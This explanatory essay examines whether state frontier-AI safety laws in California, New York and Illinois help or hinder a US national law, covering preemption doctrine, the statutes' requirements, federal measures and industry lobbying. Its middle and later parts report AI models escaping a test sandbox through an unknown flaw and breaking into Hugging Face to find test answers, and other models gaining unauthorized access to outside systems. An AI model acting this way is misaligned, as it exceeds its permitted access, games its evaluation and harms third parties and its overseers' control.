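# Federal and state AI regulation in the United States: do state laws help or hinder a national law?

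## Who regulates AI in the United States today

The federal government and the states share the power to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those that run ChatGPT and Claude. California and New York each enacted one in late 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Federal agencies apply older laws to AI where they fit. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads customers about its chatbot, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain AI. But Congress wrote those laws for other purposes, and none requires a developer to check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, or to tell a regulator if the model slips out of its control.

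Governors who signed the state laws say they want a national law too. Gavin Newsom of California called for robust federal rules in September 2026, on the day he signed two more AI bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). JB Pritzker of Illinois said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald. Some argue that the state laws make a national law less likely, delay it or weaken it. Others argue that they help bring one about, because Congress can copy rules that states have already tried, and companies facing several state laws begin to ask for a single federal one.

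The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the two California bills of September 2026 on outside audits of AI because they would set up a California-only auditing system while national and international standards were still being developed. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, supported both bills in a blog post that also urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements.

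### When federal law overrides state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption and distinguish between express, field and conflict preemption.

Express preemption is the clearest kind of preemption. Congress writes in a statute that states may not regulate a certain matter, and lawyers argue about what the words cover. For example, the federal meat inspection statute bars states from imposing slaughterhouse requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court relied on those words to strike down California's rules on how slaughterhouses must treat pigs that cannot walk.

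A court can also find preemption when the federal statute has no preemption clause. In field preemption, the court infers that Congress left the states no room to regulate a subject because federal regulation of it is so thorough, or the federal interest in it so dominant. The Supreme Court applied field preemption to the registration of foreign nationals in *Arizona v. United States* (2012), so Arizona could not punish people for failing to register, even though its rule matched the federal one.

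Conflict preemption applies when a particular state rule conflicts with a federal one. Sometimes a company cannot obey both. More often, the argument is that the state rule obstructs a federal goal, and the outcome is harder to predict. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued Honda under local law because her 1987 car had no airbag. Honda could have installed one without breaking any federal rule. But federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the Court barred the lawsuit because it would have undone that choice. The same reasoning could apply to AI. If a federal statute deliberately left a safety decision to developers, a state rule dictating that decision might be preempted even if the statute never mentioned state law.

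Congress also decides whether states may set stricter rules than its own. A federal floor allows them to. The federal minimum wage, for example, is $7.25 an hour, and many states require more. A federal ceiling forbids stricter state rules, as the meat statute does. Much of the dispute over a national AI law is about this choice. A weak federal ceiling could leave Californians with less protection than they have now, while a floor would leave companies with the several sets of rules they complain about.

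Congress may not simply order the states to stop legislating. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), which arose because New Jersey wanted to authorize sports betting, the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 federal statute that forbade states to do so. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion set two conditions for preemption. The federal provision must rest on a power that the Constitution gives to Congress, and it must regulate private conduct, by putting duties on private parties or giving them rights. A provision worded as an order to the states can still meet these conditions. The airline deregulation law of 1978 reads like an order to the states not to regulate fares and routes, but the Court treated it as valid because it gave airlines a right to set their own.

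A national law that put safety duties on AI developers and freed them from further state duties would pass this test easily. A moratorium, which would ban the enforcement of state AI laws for some years without putting federal rules in their place, is more open to challenge. Its defenders can reply that, like the airline law, it gives companies a right to act free of state control.

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and this also limits the states directly. Courts strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state business or, more rarely, that burden interstate trade far more than they benefit the state. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of those pigs are raised in other states. A state law is therefore hard to challenge merely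 because it makes companies in other states change how they work.

A federal statute can preempt state law, and so can a regulation that an agency issues under a statute, but a president's order alone cannot. So California's frontier AI law still took effect in January 2026, weeks after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

### What the state laws require

California's first attempt was much stricter than its current law. Senate Bill 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener and passed by the legislature in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and more than $100 million to train, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and build in a way to shut it down completely.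 The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or a disaster on a similar scale. Where a violation led to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

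Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems and wrote that smaller models could be just as dangerous, the Kiowa County Press reported. Other critics warned that a fixed computing threshold would go out of date, covering routine models but not small ones with dangerous abilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment's summary.

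Wiener returned in 2025 with Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which dropped most of the earlier bill's liability provisions and kept its disclosure requirements. The California Legislature's analysis lists further concessions made before the bill passed, including cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing whistleblower protection for contractors. The Assembly passed it by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

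SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, and now counts later fine-tuning towards it. The critics' worry about a fixed number therefore still applies, although the state's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change the definitions. The legislature does not have to follow its recommendations. Any company above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents. The heavier duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), which reprints the enacted text, lists these duties.

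The main duty is to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. In the framework, the developer explains how it tests whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, what it does if so, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages the risks of using the model inside the company before release. The framework covers catastrophic risks, which are risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A risk counts only if the model would contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control.

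SB 53 doesn't set a required level of safety for models. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalize it for breaking its published promises, hiding an incident or making false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can reduce its risk of breaking a promise by promising little, but it must make those promises public. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute defends this design as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can be updated.

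The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. It includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behavior and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026. The amendment, which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives in full, replaced the original article with a text that follows California's law almost word for word. The differences are important, though mostly administrative. Developers have 72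 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services collects the reports, charges the large developers for its costs and can write further reporting rules without going back to the legislature.

The Illinois General Assembly used the same template for its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) and added outside audits. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor gets access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor examines the developer's compliance but need not assess whether its framework is strict enough.

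| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
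| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Enforcing body | Attorney General; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General; new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General; state Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
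| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with later dates as above |

Lawyers disagree about whether state AI laws form a patchwork, meaning they differ so much that one company must meet several sets of rules. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call them a patchwork in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wiley calls New York's law "another unique state standard" in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model that each new state reinforces.

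The enacted texts mostly support Davis Wright Tremaine's view. A developer can write one framework and publish it once for all three states, since the required contents are nearly identical. Where the laws differ, a company can usually satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest. For example, if it reports an incident to every state within 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day deadline. The main added burdens are separate filings, separate fees and the Illinois audit. Each law also lets a developer meet some or all of its duties by complying with an approved federal rule. To prevent a patchwork of local rules, California and Illinois bar their cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

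No fourth state had joined them by early December 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also center on published safety frameworks, but neither has become law. Neither of the two California bills that Newsom signed in September 2026 adds a safety standard for AI models themselves. SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent organizations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, due by January 2029, and bars anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state law.

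Later that month, amid alarm over AI agents that had escaped their developers' control, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, released on November 18 in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state write the baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training as well as at release, and widen incident reporting. They would also let the state order the emergency shutdown of a model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature would have to act on these proposals. If it did, California would have a law at least as demanding as SB 1047, and the three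 states' rules would no longer be nearly identical.

### What the federal government has instead of a statute

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body inside the Commerce Department's standards agency, does the technical work at the federal level. It tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. Its access to models depends on agreements with their developers. The earliest date from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, agreed to let the institute examine major new models before and after release. CAISI cannot compel a company to sign an agreement, and it has no power of its own to stop a release if a test goes badly. OpenAI has since proposed strengthening CAISI and making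 it the government's main evaluator of frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

President Trump built on this voluntary approach in June 2026 with an executive order calling for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice,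 despite the order's disclaimer.

That description seems fair, though it differs from the usual picture of strict states and a lax federal government. No state can yet order a frontier model off the market under these laws, but the federal government has done so, using a power that Congress did not design for judging AI safety. State requirements are more transparent, however. SB 53 specifies exactly what a developer must file and when, while the federal terms are not public. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information on its testing framework (The Information, November 2026, "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework").

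The newest federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Arnold & Porter (November 2026), in "What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...", describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. On December 3, the White House set deadlines for them. Reuters (December 2026), in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

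Under the accord, the six companies are supposed to have auditors a year before Illinois requires any. But Illinois can fine a developer that skips its audit, while the accord is voluntary and has no such penalty. The accord also doesn't preempt state laws, so the New York and Illinois laws will still start to apply on January 1, 2027, a month before the federal minimum standards are due. Displacing them would take a federal law. The nearest thing to one is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 that would set federal rules for frontier developers and preempt state laws on model development for three years. Its sponsors have not formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

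## How state laws could lead to a national law

State laws could help bring about a national AI law in four ways. They could lead companies to ask for a single federal rule, give Congress a text to copy, and produce evidence of what works. Their sponsors could also win seats in Congress and keep working on AI legislation there. The evidence from AI is much better for some of these than for others.

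### Companies that ask for one rule

A company facing several state laws will want a federal law only if it expects the federal law to cost it less. It also has to want federal requirements, not just an end to the state ones. A company that would prefer no safety law at all can also complain about a patchwork of state laws, so the complaint alone is weak evidence that a company wants a federal law.

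OpenAI changed its position a great deal between 2025 and 2026. In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Governor Newsom asking the state not to duplicate the rules of other democratic governments. It said it had committed to testing with CAISI and intended to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the country does best with nationwide rules, citing railroads, aviation and the internet as examples. Because testing with CAISI was voluntary, the letter is better evidence that OpenAI wanted lighter state rules than that it wanted a federal statute.

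A year later OpenAI was asking for more state and federal regulation. In August 2026 it called on California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. On September 9 OpenAI backed California's two audit bills, and Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, promised to keep supporting state bills until Congress acts. OpenAI also emailed congressional offices that day urging them to act, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported. The company asked Congress for mandatory rules, including common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before a model's release,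 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

OpenAI resisted California's law, then asked for a federal one after New York and Illinois had followed California. This sequence fits the theory, but a hack explains the timing better than the state laws do. In July 2026, between the passage of the state laws and its request for a federal one, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Lehane said he wanted a federal law because AI may soon speed up its own development, which "demands more than voluntary commitments", as Shah reported for Reuters in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. He did not cite the cost of complying with three state laws, though those laws may have made OpenAI more comfortable with regulation.

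OpenAI may also have a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that expensive safety rules could become a "moat" protecting established developers from new ones. OpenAI made a similar point against state rules in 2025, writing that large firms can absorb compliance costs and early-stage teams often cannot. A company hoping to burden its rivals would want a federal law even if no state had acted, because it would reach competitors nationwide.

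It's also unclear how firmly the industry wants a binding law. At the end of September 2026, top AI executives met President Trump and endorsed an approach that favors self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). OpenAI is one of the six companies now working to meet the voluntary accord's deadlines. A company can support both the accord and a statute, but it has less reason to press for a statute once it has the accord.

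Anthropic has been more consistent. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists the company as a supporter, alongside labor and AI safety groups. In its endorsement, Anthropic wrote that it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state rules, but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, Sarah Heck, the company's head of external affairs, said that laws in two of the largest states should inspire Congress to build on them. This is the "paves the way" argument, made by a company that the laws regulate. But it does not show that state laws created the company's preference for federal rules, because Anthropic had already proposed a transparency framework for use at the federal, state or international level before any state had enacted a frontier AI law.

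Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, most wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, said SB 53 included some thoughtful provisions for startups, but he objected that it regulates how companies develop the technology. He was more worried about the precedent of states taking the lead, which could leave startups with 50 sets of rules. Anjney Midha, then a general partner at the firm, said in June 2025 that the RAISE Act would only hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. The state laws gave the firm a reason to want federal action, but Congress could block state regulation without adopting any safety rules of its own.

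### A text that Congress can copy

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Congress could also use it as a blueprint if the wording suits a federal statute and if state experience gives some reason to trust it. The second condition is harder to meet.

SB 53 grew out of a report that Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. He asked three scholars to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It recommended "trust but verify", in which developers disclose how they manage risks and outsiders check what they disclose. It also recommended that governments collect reports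 of harm from AI systems already in use, as they do for other products. Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 around these ideas (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

The legislature copied some of the report's principles into the law almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues name whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The matching sentence in the statute, which appears in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), omits third-party evaluations. California adopted most of the "trust" part of the report's approach but much less of the "verify" part. If Congress copied the statute, the national law would also be weaker on verification.

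In August 2026, CSIS published the most detailed comparison of the available texts. Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta compared nine documents to see which duties each contains, whom it binds, and which models and risks it covers. Six are state bills: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois law, and the bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The other three are the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, the commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Anthropic's proposed framework. They chose Anthropic's framework over other companies' frameworks because Anthropic wrote it for legislators.

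Caroli and Mehta found four measures in all nine documents. The developer must write a safety framework and keep it up to date, publish the framework (though it may redact parts), assess whether its models have dangerous abilities, and take steps to reduce the risks it finds. Most of the documents also require some protection against model theft, protect whistleblowers and provide for incident reports.

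The documents agree much less about scope, as this summary of the four main differences shows.

| | Narrower version | Broader version |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers only (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Developers, auditors and operators of large computing clusters (SB 1047) |
| Which models | Above 10^26 training operations (enacted state laws) | Above 10^25, or any model that the EU's AI Office designates (EU) |
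| Which risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other serious crimes with little human control; in most bills, loss of control | Also large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights (EU) |
| What counts as severe harm | 50 to 100 casualties, depending on the bill, or $1 billion in damage (current state bills) | Also serious disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm (EU) |

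These differences would matter a great deal in a federal law, because lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations could multiply the number of covered models several times. Using public estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, since developers often don't disclose their training figures.

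CSIS also found that the strictest provisions failed and the modest ones became law. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan kept SB 1047's shutdown requirement. New York's lawmakers dropped a ban on deploying high-risk models and a requirement for outside evaluation. California's legislature added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it. Caroli and Mehta suggest that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", with the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moving towards it once it had set a benchmark that industry could accept.

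Illinois is a partial exception, since its law kept the outside audit. The sample is also small. The three enacted laws share most of their wording, so they are closer to one success that two states copied than to three separate experiments. A bill's fate in a legislature is also better evidence of who opposed it than of whether it would have prevented a disaster. CSIS acknowledges this limit, describing the shared measures as a minimum that everyone involved could accept. It cites a review by the nonprofit SaferAI of companies that had published safety frameworks, in which the best performer scored 34 percent for the maturity of its risk management.

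Some advocates of regulation think SB 53 is too weak to copy. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Newsom saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Bommasani and colleagues had warned that early policy choices can shape a technology's regulation for a long time. Because SB 53 is easy to copy, it could make a national law more likely but also keep that law weak.

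The prediction that Congress will copy state laws has good support, though. Governments already borrow readily from each other's rules on frontier AI. States took the threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's 2023 executive order. Many of the same advisers and companies helped draft rules in several places. Rishi Bommasani, for example, was a lead writer of the California report and vice-chaired a working group on the European code. The Great American AI Act, which is still only a draft, uses the same core measures as the state laws. CSIS calls this perhaps the clearest sign yet of agreement.

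### Whether matching laws reduce the pressure

These two arguments are hard to combine. If companies want a federal law because state laws conflict, then states that copy one another remove that reason. A company that can satisfy California, New York and Illinois with one framework has little reason to ask Congress for a federal law.

New York is the best example. According to CSIS, an earlier version of the RAISE Act covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, as SB 1047 would have done. It also had a separate category for cheaper "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. A developer would have had to work out which of its models each state's law covered, and New York could have barred it from releasing a model that California allowed. Hochul's amendments replaced nearly all of this with California's text. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state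 legislation, had predicted that such alignment could strengthen both laws against federal preemption. When Hochul signed the act, Lehane said that OpenAI still preferred a single national standard, but he called the combination of the two states' laws a big step in the right direction.

The objection is correct that states can't maximize both the pressure on Congress and the quality of the model they offer it, because Congress is under more pressure when state laws differ but gets a better model when they agree. But there are reasons to think that matching laws still put some pressure on Congress.

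OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules in September 2026, two months after Illinois enacted its law, when the three states' requirements were about as similar as they have ever been. Conflict between state laws therefore cannot have been its main reason. This weakens the objection and the original argument about industry demand equally, since both assume that companies turn to Congress to escape conflicting laws.

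The agreement among the states may also not last. Each legislature can amend its law at any time, and Newsom's recommendations of November 2026 would take California well beyond the other two states. A company that expects the laws to diverge has a reason to get today's common text into a federal statute first, even if the laws conflict little now.

Finally, companies have to follow state AI laws on many other subjects, and these do differ. In September 2026 alone, Newsom signed bills on employers' use of automated decisions about discipline and firing and on chatbots that act as companions to children, WilmerHale notes. Testifying for a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI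 harm*. That bill would lapse if Congress passed an overlapping law. Companies may therefore keep asking for federal preemption even if the frontier laws match closely, but they would be seeking relief from state AI laws in general, not just those on frontier safety.

### What SB 53 showed in its first year

Regulators of a new technology may entrench bad rules if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that shares several contributors with the California report, SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, including federal ones. Congress will benefit only if the law captures the events that matter and the information reaches the federal government in a usable form.

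Developers send their incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Attorney General and the office may share the reports with the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but they do not have to. The statute requires the office to publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027. For most of 2026, then, members of Congress could learn little from the reports unless California chose to pass them on.

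The larger problem is what developers have to report. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, the most important AI incident of the law's first year. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The models used a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software packages to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

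At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that the law's narrow definition of an incident excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The definition is narrow partly because of concessions that helped the bill pass, and those concessions made the law less useful as a source of evidence. The California State Assembly's analysis shows that late amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. They also removed assessments of models used inside a company from the public disclosure requirements, leaving developers to send confidential summaries to the state.

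Mission Local reported that SB 53 also missed cases at Anthropic and Meta, disclosed later, in which models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The public learned about the OpenAI attack mainly from Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside researchers whom OpenAI allowed to investigate. Those researchers, from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Members of Congress demanded key records from the company, with little success. A mandatory reporting law should fill this kind of gap.

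The published frameworks are harder to judge. They let outsiders compare what companies promise, but Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Large developers must also file summaries of their internal risk assessments every quarter, even if nothing has changed. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that these summaries could become a formality unless the state analyzes and shares them. The investigation that Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened into the OpenAI attack may produce better evidence than the routine filings have.

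Still, Congress can learn from a state law that fails. California's experience is a strong argument for a federal definition of an incident that includes escapes during testing and serious near misses. In response to the summer's events, OpenAI and Newsom both proposed ways to strengthen the state's rules. Ziosi also concludes that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The attack came to light through voluntary disclosures, so Congress could have learned all this without SB 53, but the law gave lawmakers a specific example of statutory wording that they can now see was too narrow.

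### State sponsors who run for Congress

The sponsors of both original frontier AI laws ran for Congress in 2026, and one of them won. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi is leaving. His opponent, Connie Chan, conceded on November 4 (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026). Pelosi had endorsed Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, lost the June Democratic primary in Manhattan to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher (Strauss, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*, 2026).

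Money from the AI industry played a part in both campaigns. Leading the Future, a political group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had named Bores as its first target in November 2025. Wiener benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Mission Local. Neither result shows what voters think of AI regulation, because both men ran in heavily Democratic districts where voters had many other issues to consider, and Bores faced a crowded field.

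Wiener's victory gives the House a member who has drafted two frontier AI bills and negotiated one of them into law. In September he joined Bores and other lawmakers in calling for frontier companies to slow down, so he is likely to keep working on the subject. But he will arrive in January 2027 with no seniority. His colleagues from California will include Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, who opposed SB 1047 and told Mission Local they did not regret it. Khanna wants federal regulation, so he and Wiener could work together on a national bill. They might find it harder to agree on preemption, because a strong federal ceiling would override the law Wiener spent two years getting passed.

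## How state laws could hold back a national law

Lofgren, Khanna and other California Democrats in Congress opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing in part that frontier AI is a matter for the federal government. Some critics of state legislation go further and say that it makes a national law less likely, later or weaker. This could happen in several ways, and the evidence for them varies widely. Much of the criticism in 2024, however, was that SB 1047 was a bad bill, which is a separate claim.

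### The dispute over SB 1047

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The same month, the think tank ITIF objected that the bill would undermine better work in Washington. ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* describes federal work only in the executive branch. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI, the Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was asking industry and academics how to develop safety standards. ITIF wanted national standards that preempt state ones and said California should not "duplicate and convolute" the process.

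ITIF did not explain how a California law would stop NIST from finishing its standards. The version of the bill it reviewed required developers to follow guidance from NIST, the state and industry. ITIF thought this unworkable, but the requirement would have given NIST's voluntary guidance legal force in California. The federal effort proved fragile for another reason, as President Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after taking office in January 2025, months after Newsom had vetoed SB 1047.

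Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made a fuller case in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (June 2024). They doubted that California could recruit the staff to oversee frontier models, and they warned of a patchwork of state laws. Their most basic objection was that California's legislature could decide how much risk the whole country should take, because most of the AI labs are there, even though most Americans have no vote in the state.

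They wanted Congress to preempt state rules on developing AI models and leave states free to regulate many uses of AI, such as hiring. They suggested three ways to do this. Congress could forbid state laws that hinder the release of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It could reserve technical standards to federal agencies such as NIST. Or it could limit state liability laws, so that courts would presume the user responsible for what happens with a model unless the evidence showed otherwise. None of these would have imposed a federal safety duty on developers.

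Ball and Rozenshtein also suggested that Congress may have chosen not to act. Senators had discussed catastrophic risk at length in 2023, but their bipartisan plan of 2024 emphasized research spending and the enforcement of existing laws. If Congress had decided against a safety law, SB 1047 could not have crowded one out. So although the essay supports preemption, it gives little support to the idea that the bill was holding up a national law. Ball and Rozenshtein also read a lot into the Senate plan, which left the question open by asking committees to work out when testing before release should be mandatory.

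OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in an August letter to Wiener, arguing that the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is a national security matter for federal agencies. It warned of a patchwork of state laws, and of states competing with those agencies for scarce experts. It also listed bills in Congress that it supported, which covered the AI Safety Institute, wider access to AI research resources, and AI education. As OpenAI described them, none required a developer to test a model.

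Senator Scott Wiener replied the same day in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but said it had not done so and he doubted that it would. He added that by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law. He also said that OpenAI did not criticize a single provision of the bill in its letter. That is nearly right, but OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols, though not to what the protocols would contain.

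The California Democrats' argument changed over two weeks that August. On August 7, Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, sent Wiener a letter almost entirely about the bill's content (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that the science of AI safety was too young to support legal requirements, that the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers, and that developers would stop releasing open-source models for fear of liability. She did not say that a California law would hinder a federal one. On August 15, she and seven other California Democrats made similar points to Newsom, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024).

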